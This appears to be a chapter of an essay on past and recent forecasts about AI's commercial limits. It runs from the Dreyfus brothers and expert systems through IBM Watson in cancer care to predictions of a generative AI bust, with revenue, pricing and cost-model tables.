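In 1984 the Dreyfus brothers wrote, "No program using rules extracted from experts will ever surpass those experts." They supported this with the records of well-known programs. Arthur Samuel's draughts program once beat a state champion, but the world champion defeated it in six games by post. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet £500 that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won. McCarthy, who mentions having £250 at stake on chess programs improving by 1978, probably bet against him. In 1984 Levy beat the computer world champion by four games to none.

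The medical program Internist-I provided the clearest comparison. Given the laboratory results of 19 patients with 43 confirmed diagnoses between them, it missed 18 diagnoses, while hospital clinicians missed 15 and a committee of specialists missed 8. The brothers correctly concluded that Internist-I could not match experts, but it did almost as well as the clinicians. A hospital with no specialists might have found it useful, depending on the program's price and how long its answers took to check.

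McCarthy (1986), in *Reply to Dreyfus's*, called the history the brothers gave "approximately correct as far as it goes". He said he had always thought AI was likely to be a difficult scientific problem.

The Dreyfus brothers did not date their forecast or say that sales would fall. In the version from about 1997, they remark with hindsight that selling shares in expert system companies would have been a good idea, because almost all of the companies had gone out of business. They also predict that researchers will give up trying to make intelligent computers out of rules by the end of the century. This was largely right, but they made the prediction only about three years before the century ended.

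Their reason also explains poorly which products survived, because the expert systems that companies kept used hand-written rules, as did the ones they dropped. A program that is competent at best can still be worth its cost, since companies rarely needed one to surpass their best specialist. At DEC, for example, XCON only had to outdo the technical editors who checked orders.

### What learning systems changed

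The Dreyfus brothers claimed a capability ceiling for all machines, and also a narrower one for programs that use rules taken from experts. They made the broader claim in 1984, when they wrote that most expertise depended on human qualities that no machine could ever mimic. They used the narrower wording again in January 1986, in *Why Computers May Never Think like People*, where they wrote of computers "used as logic machines". The published summary of *Mind Over Machine* contains both versions. It says that computers will never replicate human intuition, but also that AI is not impossible and that only the current research programme is fatally flawed.

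Chess is a difficult case for the narrow claim. The brothers had counted chess programs among expert systems, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using a scoring formula that grandmasters had helped design. They could reply that Deep Blue won by examining some 200 million positions a second, not by following experts' rules. That would be consistent with their account of human skill, but it would also mean that a machine can beat experts without that skill.

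In most other fields the narrow claim has held up well. Programs reached expert level in vision, speech and language after engineers stopped writing rules and trained neural networks on very large numbers of examples. This training resembles the brothers' description of experts, who compare each new situation with thousands of old ones. In 1988 Dreyfus and Dreyfus described the contest in AI between people who used computers to manipulate symbols and those who had them model the brain and learn. Most of the field then favored symbols. Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM that a standard 1983 textbook had dismissed learning networks in two sentences.

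The same success refutes the broad claim, made in the summary of *Mind Over Machine*, that a device with human-like intelligence would need a body and an upbringing more or less like ours. Language models have neither, yet they now do expert work in mathematics and programming. Hubert Dreyfus made a more defensible claim in an essay on talking to computers in ordinary language. He wrote that this was not impossible in principle, but that there were good reasons to doubt current techniques would ever achieve it. Like Bar-Hillel's argument about translation, the brothers' argument holds only for programs whose makers write in the knowledge by hand.

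Read narrowly, their argument allowed for AI to recover through a different kind of machine, which it eventually did. The argument gave no reason to expect the older, rule-based systems to keep selling, yet sales of mainframe toolkits for them were still growing after the Lisp machine market had collapsed.

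## IBM Watson in medicine

The Dreyfus brothers had written about programs built on rules taken from experts. Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, depended on experts almost as heavily, although IBM sold it as a machine that learned. IBM began selling it in about 2014, three years after the original Watson won *Jeopardy!* by searching a large body of text for possible answers and ranking them by the evidence it found. An IBM vice president told the trade magazine *Adweek* that customers who embraced the technology could "outthink cancer".

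By 2017 IBM's Watson health division had 7,000 employees, and the company saw health care as a $200 billion market. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation republished from the medical news site STAT, found a much smaller business. More than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreements to use Watson for Oncology, but only two of the adopters were in the United States.

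### How the program chose a treatment

A hospital entered a patient's details, and the program sorted the possible treatments into green (recommended), orange (for consideration) and red (not recommended). It also searched the medical literature for articles to support its advice. But the advice came from about two dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. For each cancer, they went through one kind of patient after another with IBM's engineers and decided which treatments should be green. Later they trained the program further on cases from their own hospital.

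At a session on bladder cancer, three specialists discussed what to recommend after six rounds of chemotherapy had failed. No trial had answered the question, but they still had to choose a colour rating. Watson learned from these doctors' treatment preferences rather than from data on patient survival. It could therefore reproduce the judgement of good specialists but had no way to improve on it, although an IBM salesman had said it could find "even new approaches" to cancer care.

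The program was also expensive to keep up to date, as DEC's XCON had been. Doctors and engineers spent nearly six years training it on seven cancers. Mark Kris, its lead trainer, called updating it a struggle and recalled that the guidelines for every patient with metastatic lung cancer once changed within a week.

Hospitals paid $200 to $1,000 a patient for Watson, so one that treated 500 patients annually would have paid $100,000 to $500,000 a year. Some also paid for consulting, and linking Watson to their medical records was expensive. Jupiter Medical Center in Florida instead had a nurse type in patients' details, which took about 90 minutes a week. Its oncologists still had to choose the treatment. One of them told STAT that the articles Watson provided were helpful, but that he had learned nothing new from it.

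Watson was far more useful to a hospital in Mongolia that had no cancer specialists than to hospitals that had them. The Mongolian hospital's doctors followed the program's advice almost every time. The program was therefore worth most to hospitals without specialists, which probably had the least money to spend on it.

### The MD Anderson audit

IBM's best-documented failure in medicine was a separate project, the Oncology Expert Advisor. The University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston hired IBM to build it in June 2012. The program was supposed to read patients' records and the research literature, recommend treatments and match patients with clinical trials.

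The university's auditors published their review in February 2017. The computing magazine CIO reported that MD Anderson had paid almost $40 million to IBM and more than $21 million to the consulting firm PwC. The total was $62.1 million. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership*, it covered only outside firms, not the hospital's own staff or equipment. The first payment had been $2.4 million. The Medical Republic's *When it comes to medical care, the dreams of artificial intelligence* reports that MD Anderson had sought competing bids for only one of the seven service agreements, and had paid some invoices in full whether or not the work was done.

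MD Anderson extended its contract with IBM 12 times as the project grew. The first version covered one type of leukaemia. The hospital added five more types after eight months, and lung cancer two years later. In 2016 it replaced its medical records system, ClinicStation, with one from Epic. The trial versions had used ClinicStation, and nobody adapted the program to Epic. IBM ended its support that September, before any doctor had used the program in ordinary care.

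The auditors examined purchasing and explicitly gave no opinion on whether the program worked. The audit is therefore strong evidence of high costs and poor integration, but it can't rule out a failure of capability. Engadget's *Watson-based cancer project paused after running aground* (2017) printed in full a statement in which IBM pointed to the auditors' mention of 90 percent accuracy in lung cancer. But Lynda Chin, who led the project, described a failure of capability to STAT. She said her team spent countless hours trying to get Watson to cope with the abbreviations, shorthand and mistakes in medical records, which proved much harder than anyone had expected. She considered the lack of data a bigger obstacle, because even 10,000 lung cancer patients were too few to show which treatments suited which people.

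In *More Trainwreck Thoughts*, Dinsmore doubts that messy records ended the project, because the team had already worked with such records when it asked for money to cover more diseases. Dinsmore blames bad management and a lack of demand. Chin had told the auditors that outside hospitals showed little interest in trying the program.

Dinsmore also quotes a contract term that may help explain why the project kept growing. Once the program was fully in use, MD Anderson would owe IBM about a third of the value it produced, with a minimum of 450,000 dollars a month, or 5.4 million a year. The hospital treated only about 300 patients a year with the first disease, so the minimum fee would have been 18,000 dollars per patient. To lower that to 1,000 dollars, the highest price of Watson for Oncology, the hospital would have needed 5,400 patients a year. Adding diseases would have spread the fee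 over more patients, but it also made the program harder to finish.

### How often doctors agreed with Watson

Most research on Watson for Oncology measured how often it agreed with a hospital's own doctors. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine studies from China, India and South Korea. Seven of them, with 1,738 patients, gave a full breakdown of how the program rated the treatment the doctors chose.

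| Watson's rating of the doctors' choice | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 959 | 55% |
| For consideration | 503 | 29% |
| Not recommended | 166 | 10% |
| Not among its options | 110 | 6% |

The agreement rate is 84 percent if the first two rows count as agreement and 55 percent if only the first does. The higher figure is generous because a program that offers several acceptable treatments has several chances to match the doctors.

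In *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology*, Choi, Chung and colleagues (2019) examined the disagreements more closely. They compared the program's recommendations with the treatments chosen by a team of doctors at a South Korean hospital for 65 patients with advanced stomach cancer. The team's choice matched the program's first recommendation for 27 patients (41.5 percent) and one of its acceptable options, including the first, for 57 (87.7 percent). The table groups the reasons for the 38 choices that differed from the first recommendation.

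| Why the choice was not Watson's first recommendation | Patients |
|---|---|
| The doctors preferred S-1, a drug in routine use in Korea but not in the United States | 19 |
| They preferred a different drug combination for tumours with the HER2 protein | 11 |
| The patient wanted to join a clinical trial | 3 |
| The patient's insurance did not cover the drug | 3 |
| Watson took no account of a complicated medical history | 2 |

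Only the last two cases were plainly failures to take in the facts about a patient. Most of the others would have arisen even if the program had reproduced the New York doctors' advice perfectly, so by the perfect-machine test they are commercial objections about fitting the product to another country's medicine. The agreement rates are less certain. Choi and colleagues write in one place that the team made its decisions before the program analysed the cases, and in another that the team consulted the program's options first. If the doctors saw those options first, they may have agreed with the program more often than they would have on their own.

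A Danish hospital dropped the program after its doctors agreed with only about 33 percent of its advice, but high agreement did not make the program worth buying either. At Bumrungrad International Hospital in Thailand, staff added local treatments to bring the program's advice closer to the doctors' own, and the doctors then saw little point in having their own advice repeated. The program was worth its fee to a hospital with good specialists only if its advice differed from theirs and was right. None of these studies tested whether patients did better, so they could not show that the differing advice was right.

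### Unsafe recommendations

In July 2018 STAT reported on slides that Andrew Norden, then a senior doctor at IBM Watson Health, had presented inside the company in June and July 2017. The slides described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations", according to Healthcare Dive. According to the slides, Watson had been poorly trained, using a few invented cases and the opinions of a few specialists (Becker's Hospital Review, *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds*). IBM called the account inaccurate and out of date, and Fortune (2018) noted that no patients had been harmed. The slides don't give an error rate, but they show that IBM's own medical staff had serious doubts about the product while the company was selling it.

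A South Korean surgeon, Taewoo Kang, had described a similar problem in 2017. For some breast cancer patients whose disease had not reached the lymph nodes, Watson recommended a type of drug that he normally used only when it had spread there. As evidence, it displayed a study of that type of drug, but in breast cancer patients whose cancer had spread, and it could not explain its choice.

### Schank's attack on IBM's claims

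Roger Schank, who had warned about company AI groups in 1984, attacked Watson on 19 November 2015 in *The fraudulent claims made by IBM about Watson and AI* (Schank, 2015). He was responding to an advertisement in which Watson told Bob Dylan that his songs were about how "time passes" and "love fades". Schank replied that anyone who remembered the 1960s knew Dylan as a protest singer. The songs seldom name the war or the movement they belong to, so a program that counts words will miss the connection. Schank also gave the example of someone worried about a friend who is buying a lot of sleeping pills. A person understands at once that the friend may be suicidal, though nobody has mentioned suicide.

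Schank concluded that Watson did not reason and wrote, "Watson is a fraud." He immediately added that its processing of words might be valuable to some people, but that the advertising was fraudulent. His post ends with the forecast "AI winter is coming soon." He thought the AI winter of the 1980s had come from promising things that AI could not do, and that IBM was making such promises again.

Schank described a near-term limit on capability, not a limit on all machines. In a May 2016 post, he wrote that a computer could "of course" think creatively in principle, but that the machines then on sale could not. In *Is IBM trying to kill off AI research*, Schank (2016) asked whether searching millions of pages could help in health care and answered "Probably". His evidence was IBM's publicity, not a test of the medical products. He also had a stake in the argument, since he wanted funders to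 return to the kind of AI he had worked on.

### Kisner's forecast

James Kisner, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, made the commercial case in July 2017. His report called Watson "one of the most complete cognitive platforms available", but warned that many projects needed so much consulting work to gather and prepare data that some organisations balked at hiring IBM (Lange, *Why Jefferies Is Taking a Backseat on IBM*, 12 July 2017). Kisner called Watson a "finicky eater" of data (Feldman, *Financial Analyst Takes Critical Look at IBM Watson*, 2017). His main example was MD Anderson.

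Kisner and two colleagues also expected Watson and the sales it brought with it to supply 3 percent of IBM's earnings per share in 2019, or 5 percent if things went well. In the middle case, IBM would barely recover its cost of capital, the return investors could expect from similar risks elsewhere. In the worst case, IBM would lose value, according to *IBM's Watson Could Be Destroying Shareholder Value* (2017). IBM disclosed very little about Watson's finances, so nobody outside the company can check these percentages.

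A price cut from the previous autumn illustrates Kisner's point about consulting. In October 2016 IBM had reduced the charge for Watson Conversation, its chatbot service, from 0.89 to 0.25 cents a query, but the work of preparing data for the software was not getting cheaper. A customer with a million queries saved 6,400 dollars, which would have paid for only a few days of a consultant's time.

Kisner's argument that IBM was losing the competition for AI specialists was weaker. His evidence was that Amazon had more than ten times as many job advertisements as IBM, but Feldman points out that Google, one of the leaders in AI, had fewer than IBM.

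### The sale and the two explanations

In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners. The companies did not announce a price, but press reports put it at more than $1 billion. IBM had paid $2.6 billion in 2016 for Truven, a health data company whose databases were part of the sale. If the reports were roughly right, IBM recovered well under half of what it had paid for Truven alone.

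Both men were right about Watson in medicine. Kisner had said that preparing data and paying consultants would limit adoption and returns. Few hospitals bought the cancer program, connecting records was expensive, and IBM gave up the business. Schank had said that Watson did not understand what it read and that IBM's claims were false. Chin's team struggled to get Watson to read records, and doctors in New York supplied the treatment advice that IBM credited to a learning machine.

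The two explanations overlap. A program that could read a doctor's notes the way another doctor does would have needed much less data preparation, so part of the cost that worried Kisner came from the weakness Schank described. Hospitals with good specialists might also have paid the consulting bills if Watson had found better treatments than their own doctors did. Its failure to do so was one of capability, though it had as much to do with missing data on patients' outcomes as with language.

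Schank's reason was less useful for predicting which products would fail. In the same post he wrote that Google worked "well enough for our needs", although he believed it too only matched words. By his own account, a program could succeed without understanding. Google's users put up with its limits because searches were free and they could skip a bad result in a moment, while a hospital that bought Watson had to pay fees, enter data and have a specialist check the advice.

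Schank deserves credit for writing 20 months before Kisner, when doctors at MD Anderson were still praising the project in the press. Kisner already knew the project had failed, so his report was partly an explanation of that failure rather than purely a forecast.

Kisner and Schank disagreed most about the future of AI outside Watson, and Kisner was clearly right. He reported that private investment in AI had grown by more than half in 2016, to $4.25 billion, and named the chipmaker Nvidia as the biggest winner from wider adoption. Schank expected a winter for the whole field and wrote in May 2016 that the idea of AI progressing was "patently absurd". He dismissed machine learning as matching that produced canned responses, but it later gave computers much of the language ability he had found missing in Watson. Watson Health failed while the wider AI industry was booming, and OpenAI released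 ChatGPT ten months after IBM announced the sale.

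## Forecasts of a generative AI bust since 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a year some investors were asking whether sales of generative AI could ever pay for the computers it needed. They made their forecasts while the boom was still growing. These forecasts are a fairer test than the older cases because nobody can have picked them for coming true. But several have no deadline, and others have one that has not yet passed.

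### David Cahn's missing revenue

On 20 June 2024 David Cahn, a partner at a venture capital firm, published Sequoia's *AI’s $600B Question*. He started with Nvidia, the main maker of chips for generative AI, and worked out how much revenue those chips would have to bring in to justify their cost. If *N* is Nvidia's expected annual revenue, the answer is

*R* = *N* × 2 × 2.

The first doubling covers the building, electricity and other data centre costs, which together roughly equal the cost of the chips. The second allows a 50 percent gross margin for the companies that rent the computing and sell products made with it. Cahn's total of $600 billion implies that *N* was $150 billion. Even on generous assumptions about what the large technology companies would earn from AI, he calculated a shortfall of $500 billion. In September 2023 the same calculation had given a total of $200 billion and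 a shortfall of $125 billion.

This comparison makes the hole look bigger than it was. In the 2023 version, which Buteau quotes, Cahn wrote that *R* is what the chips must earn over their lifetime. If they last four years, the chips bought in one year need to earn $150 billion a year. If Nvidia sold the same amount every year, four years' worth of chips would be in use at once, and yearly revenue would have to reach $600 billion. But when sales are growing fast, most of the chips have only just started to earn, so the revenue needed that year is lower.

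Cahn's reasons were commercial. Anyone with enough money could build a data centre and rent out chips by the hour, so he expected competition to push rents down towards the cost of running the chips. He also expected better chips to make existing ones lose value quickly. He thought AI would create huge economic value, and that cheap computing would help start-ups while investors lost money. He did not say when this would happen, but he predicted that Nvidia's next chip, the B100, would bring "a final surge in demand".

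### Jim Covello's trillion-dollar problem

Five days later Goldman Sachs published *Gen AI* (Nathan and Grimberg, 2024), a collection of interviews on whether spending on AI would pay off. Jim Covello, the bank's head of global equity research, estimated in his interview that the data centres, power supplies and applications would cost more than $1 trillion over several years, and asked, "What $1tn problem will AI solve?"

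Covello's answer was partly about cost. His team had found that AI could update the historical figures in its company models faster than a person could, but at six times the cost. He did not expect AI to get much cheaper, because Nvidia had no serious competitor. He compared Nvidia with ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Over twenty years, the price of ASML's machines had risen from tens of millions of dollars to, in some cases, hundreds of millions.

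Covello also argued that AI was nowhere near good enough even for basic tasks such as summarising text, where it often produced nonsense. He struggled to believe that it would "ever" reason well enough to replace human interactions. The first is a near-term capability limit, and the second comes close to a capability ceiling. His forecast therefore combines commercial and capability reasons, although people often remember it as an argument about money.

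Covello guessed that investors' enthusiasm might begin to fade if important uses did not become more apparent within 12 to 18 months, or by the end of 2025 at the latest. He warned that bubbles can take a long time to burst. He expected companies to keep spending until their profits fell, and advised investors to keep their shares in chip makers.

### Gartner's abandoned projects

In July 2024 the research firm Gartner (2024) predicted that companies would abandon at least 30 percent of generative AI projects after a proof of concept, or small trial, by the end of 2025. Its reasons were poor data, weak risk controls, rising costs and unclear business value. It estimated that the more ambitious projects cost between $5 million and $20 million.

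Gartner later reported that companies had abandoned at least half of their generative AI projects. Gartner's *Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail* lists the same four causes in almost the same words, and Computer Weekly's *Why 50% of GenAI projects fail* dates the count to the end of 2025. Gartner was assessing its own forecast and did not explain how it counted, except to say that it had analysed hundreds of projects. However, an S&P survey supports the figure. According to Horwath HTL's *Case Study Directory*, S&P found that companies scrapped an average of 46 percent of their generative AI trials before putting them into use. The share of companies that abandoned most of their AI projects rose from 17 percent in 2024 to 42 percent in 2025.

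Gartner's forecast came true, but it was an easy one, because companies run trials to find out which ideas to drop. Gartner did not give the share of ordinary software trials that companies abandon for comparison. It also wasn't a forecast of a bust, since a company that drops five trials out of ten can spend more on AI the next year if the other five work.

In June 2025, Gartner made a similar forecast about AI agents. It expected companies to cancel more than 40 percent of their agent projects by the end of 2027, again because of costs, unclear value and weak controls (Gartner, 2025). This time its analyst Anushree Verma added that current models were not mature enough to pursue complicated business goals on their own, so the forecast mixes commercial and capability reasons. She also thought that many of the projects did not need agents. In the same announcement, Gartner predicted that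 a third of business applications would include agents by 2028, up from less than 1 percent in 2024, so it expected many failures within a growing market.

In May 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2027, 40 percent of large organisations would withdraw autonomous agents or give them less freedom after accidents exposed gaps in their controls. This forecast counts organisations, whereas the earlier one counts projects. A bank that restricts one agent out of fifty would count towards the 2026 forecast but hardly affect the earlier one.

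### The claim that 95 percent of pilots failed

The best-known figure on failed projects came from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by Aditya Challapally and colleagues at NANDA, an MIT group that works on networks of AI agents. The figure described the first half of 2025 and was not a forecast, but many commentators took it as a sign that the boom was about to end.

Challapally and colleagues interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 business leaders at conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced projects. They counted a tool as a success if it had gone beyond a pilot and had a measurable effect, and they looked for a return about six months after the pilot. They reported how many organisations reached each stage.

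| Kind of tool | Investigated it | Ran a pilot | Implemented it successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbots | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Tools built for a particular business task | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The 95 percent figure comes from the second row of the table and includes organisations that never ran a pilot. Of those that did, one in four succeeded with a specialised tool and four in five with a general chatbot. Two later accounts changed the claim further, and neither matches the table. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘At some point you’ve got to make money’*, writes that 95 percent of organisations reported no return on their pilots, while Horwath HTL says that 95 percent of pilots made no measurable difference to profit.

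The sample was also so small that five percent of the 52 organisations is two or three. People who attend a conference on AI may not be typical of business leaders, and most of the evidence was what they said, not company accounts. Six months is a short time to judge a system that changes how an office works. Critics such as the research firm Futuriom also pointed out that NANDA had an interest in the result, because it was developing technology for agents and the study recommended agents that could learn and remember.

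The study is more useful on why the specialised tools failed. Users complained that the tools did not remember corrections, a near-term capability limit that the buyers of expert systems would have recognised. They also complained that the tools did not fit the way they worked, which is a problem of integration cost. The same people often used ordinary chatbots for their own work, sometimes without telling their employers, and a count of official projects does not include any benefit from that.

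### Michael Burry and the life of a chip

Michael Burry, an investor famous for predicting the American housing crash of 2008, criticized the accounting of companies that buy AI chips. In November 2025 he estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He thought this would inflate profits by 26.9 percent at Oracle and 20.8 percent at Meta, according to *The ‘Big Short’ investor betting $1 billion against the AI bubble* (Roytburg, 2025).

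Depreciation spreads the cost of a machine over the years its owner expects to use it. Suppose a company buys chips for $60 billion. Depreciating them over three years reduces its profit by $20 billion a year, while depreciating them over six years reduces it by $10 billion a year. Profit under the six-year schedule is therefore $10 billion higher in each of the first three years and $10 billion lower in each of the next three. If a company using the six-year schedule finds that the chips are worthless after three years, it has to write off the remaining $30 billion at once.

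Companies did lengthen their depreciation schedules. In January 2025, Meta began spreading the cost of some servers over 5.5 years, up from four to five. Meanwhile, Nvidia was releasing new chips every 12 to 18 months. Jim Morrow, a fund manager who agreed with Burry, told Roytburg that $35 billion of chips waiting for electricity lost a billion dollars in value every month. That figure assumes the chips last about three years; if they lasted six, the monthly loss would be about half a billion dollars.

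Burry's reason was entirely commercial, and he made no claim about what AI could do. His argument would apply equally to any machine whose owner overestimated how long it would last. His forecast was also narrower than a forecast of a bust, since a company can misstate its profits and still have plenty of customers.

A year later, the evidence went against one of his assumptions. *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* (Duprey, 2026) reports that rents for some older chips had risen, according to Silicon Data, which tracks them. Nvidia told investors in August 2026 that cloud companies were using all of its chips and that supply would stay tight until at least the end of its 2028 fiscal year. But high rents during a shortage are weak evidence of what rents will be afterward, and Duprey notes that Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips could relieve the shortage and weaken demand for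 the old ones. A chip bought in 2025 and depreciated over six years has to keep earning until 2031, so it is too early to judge Burry's forecast.

### Forecasts from the limits of the technology

The psychologist Gary Marcus had criticised neural networks for years before ChatGPT. In his August 2023 essay *What If Generative AI Turned Out to Be a Dud?*, he argued that hallucination, the programs' tendency to state falsehoods confidently, might not be solved soon, and that if it wasn't, the industry would earn far less than investors expected. In March 2024 he predicted that the year would bring price wars, no reliable fix for hallucinations, and only modest adoption and profits, which fairly described most of 2024.

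Marcus was less accurate about timing. In August 2024, during a fall in technology shares, he wrote that the bubble might collapse within days or weeks, but investment kept growing.

His forecast is mixed because it combined a near-term capability limit with a conclusion about revenue. The capability claim has held up better. Language models still state falsehoods, but customers have paid far more for them than he expected.

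Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, quantified his doubts in the Goldman Sachs collection. He started with an estimate that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks in the American economy. A study of computer vision suggested that automating only 23 percent of such tasks would be cost-effective within ten years, so he multiplied the two figures to get 4.6 percent of all tasks. He assumed that AI would save 27 percent of the labour cost of each. After adjusting for labour being only part of the cost of production, he calculated that productivity would rise by at most 0.66 percent over the decade. He lowered this to 0.53 percent to account for tasks that are harder for AI to learn.

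Goldman's own economist, Joseph Briggs, expected a gain of about 9 percent, 17 times as much. Most of the difference arose because Briggs assumed companies would automate 25 percent of tasks and counted the new work that displaced employees would do.

Acemoglu's forecast also mixes commercial and capability reasons. The 23 percent figure is a judgement about commercial viability, but he defended his low total partly by doubting that larger models would get much better at complicated work. He thought it unlikely that AI would do science without people in charge even within thirty years. He did not predict a bust and had no firm view of how much money companies would waste on AI. His figures run to 2034, so it is too early to check them.

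### Sales and profits by late 2026

Nvidia's sales have not followed the course Cahn expected, since the surge that came with the B100 was not the last. In the quarter ending 25 October 2026, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion, up 110 percent from a year earlier, and its gross margin was about 75 percent. Its shares fell 26 percent in the month to 13 November, but revenue was still rising, and Duprey links the fall to the chief executive's resignation.

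Cahn's hole, however, has grown much larger. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter, a rate of $520 billion a year. Applied to that annual rate, Cahn's formula gives almost $2.1 trillion, three and a half times his figure for 2024.

Revenue from AI products has grown too. When Cahn wrote, OpenAI had by far the highest sales of any generative AI company, at $3.4 billion a year. Anthropic alone took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, more than 13 times its revenue in the same months of 2025, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), which describes the papers the company filed before selling shares to the public.

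The same papers show a net loss of $80.7 billion, but about $72.4 billion of it is an accounting charge rather than a sign of a bust. The charge arose because notes that investors can convert into shares had become more valuable. The loss from operations was $693 million, down from $2.1 billion a year before, and the business generated $3.9 billion in cash. Excluding pay in shares and some donations, Anthropic's operating margin rose from minus 13 percent in the first quarter to plus 19 percent in the second.

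These results count against the claim that nobody can sell generative AI for more than it costs to run, but they don't settle whether the whole investment will be profitable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, which is more than 24 years of revenue at the rate of early 2026. Mowshowitz also notes that the company's growth slowed in the third quarter. Five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, so a change of plan at a few companies could greatly affect its revenue.

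Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have kept increasing their capital spending on AI. George Lee of Goldman Sachs, who is more optimistic than Covello, expects the world to eventually spend $7 trillion to $8 trillion on data centres and other infrastructure. Lee thinks AI will have to create new economic activity to pay for this, because taking business from existing companies would not be enough.

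Use of AI is harder to measure than sales. The US Census Bureau found that just under 4 percent of American businesses were using AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, and about 9 percent in the middle of 2025. Gartner surveyed 360 managers of business software at larger organisations in May and June 2025 and found that 75 percent were testing or introducing some kind of AI agent, or already had one (Gartner, 2025). The two findings are compatible because the Census Bureau includes small businesses and asks about regular production, while Gartner's figure includes pilots.

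In June 2026 Covello called consumers' adoption of AI "magnificent", admitted that it had far exceeded his expectations, and accepted that the technology had advanced rapidly. But he told a Goldman podcast that companies introducing AI were in many ways losing more money than two years earlier. Lichtenberg writes that Covello had originally allowed 18 months to two years, but in the 2024 interview the period was 12 to 18 months. Covello now says there may be a problem if people are still saying it is early in another two years, which moves the date to mid-2028.

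The table gives the standing of each forecast in December 2026.

| Forecast | Made | Reason | Deadline | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cahn: the B100 will bring a final surge in demand for Nvidia's chips | June 2024 | Commercial | None | Failed |
| Cahn: AI revenue will not cover the investment, and investors will lose | June 2024 | Commercial | None | Open |
| Covello: enthusiasm may fade unless important uses appear | June 2024 | Mixed | End of 2025 | Not borne out, since uses appeared |
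| Covello: AI's costs may not fall much | June 2024 | Commercial | None | Failed for the price of using a model |
| Acemoglu: AI will raise productivity by about 0.5 percent | 2024 | Mixed | 2034 | Open |
| Gartner: companies will abandon at least 30 percent of projects | July 2024 | Commercial | End of 2025 | Came true |
| Marcus: the bubble may collapse within weeks | August 2024 | Mixed | Autumn 2024 | Failed |
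| Gartner: companies will cancel over 40 percent of agent projects | June 2025 | Mixed | End of 2027 | Open |
| Burry: companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion | November 2025 | Commercial | End of 2028 | Open |
| Gartner: 40 percent of large organisations will restrict or withdraw agents | May 2026 | Commercial | 2027 | Open |

Forecasters who relied on commercial reasons have still made errors. The one clear success was a forecast of abandoned trials, which came true while total spending was rising. In *AI in 2026*, Cahn made a more cautious forecast of delays to data centres but faster adoption by users. Anthropic's growth is consistent with faster adoption.

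### How a commercial forecast goes out of date

A commercial reason depends on prices and error rates at a particular time. The table below gives OpenAI's list prices for its main models in dollars per million tokens, the pieces of words that companies use to measure text. The last column gives the cost of reading a 5,000-token document (roughly 3,750 words) and writing a 500-token summary.

| Date | Model | Text read | Text written | One summary |
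|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $30.00 | $60.00 | 18.0 cents |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $10.00 | $30.00 | 6.5 cents |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | $5.00 | $15.00 | 3.3 cents |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o, updated | $2.50 | $10.00 | 1.8 cents |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | $2.00 | $8.00 | 1.4 cents |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | $1.25 | $10.00 | 1.1 cents |

The cost of a summary fell by a factor of 16 in 29 months, while the models improved. Covello had doubted that this would happen, but the software analyst Kash Rangan had argued in the same Goldman collection that it would. His example was a Sun server that cost $64,000 in 1997. Three years later, buyers could get the same capability for a fiftieth of the price.

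List prices exaggerate the saving on harder tasks, because newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the customer pays for those tokens too. If GPT-5 wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning before its summary, the cost would rise to 6.1 cents, close to the late 2023 price. Companies also use the models more as prices fall. Gartner found that some projects worked well in a trial but became too expensive once thousands of employees were using them.

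But the model's price was never the main cost of a short summary. Five minutes of checking by an employee paid $30 an hour costs $2.50. Even if the model's price had fallen from 18 cents to nothing, the total cost would have dropped by only 7 percent. As in ALPAC's break-even formula, errors matter much more than the machine's price.

Reliability has also improved quickly. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as design and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a client would find the result at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time met this standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 met it on 41.3 percent.

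A simple model shows what this means for a buyer. Suppose a freelancer charges *h*, and the buyer lets an agent try first. Running the agent costs *r*, checking the result costs *c*, and the agent succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails, the buyer pays the freelancer after all. The expected cost is *r* + *c* + (1 − *p*)*h*, so trying the agent saves money when

*r* + *c* < *p* × *h*.

Take a project for which the freelancer charges $200, the agent costs $10 to run and somebody spends $30 worth of time checking.

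| Success rate | Most the buyer can afford to spend on running and checking | Expected cost with the agent | Expected cost if the agent were free to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $5.00 | $235.00 | $225.00 |
| 41.3% | $82.60 | $157.40 | $147.40 |

In October 2025 an analyst could have correctly told this buyer that agents were not worth using, even if they were free. Thirteen months later, following the same advice would have cost the buyer more than $40 a project. These figures are based on the assumptions that the checker always recognises a good result, that a failed attempt is worthless, and that all projects are alike. A buyer who knows which projects the agent is good at can save more by sending it only those. The agent still fails on most projects, so a forecaster who said in 2025 that it could not replace freelancers in general would still be right.

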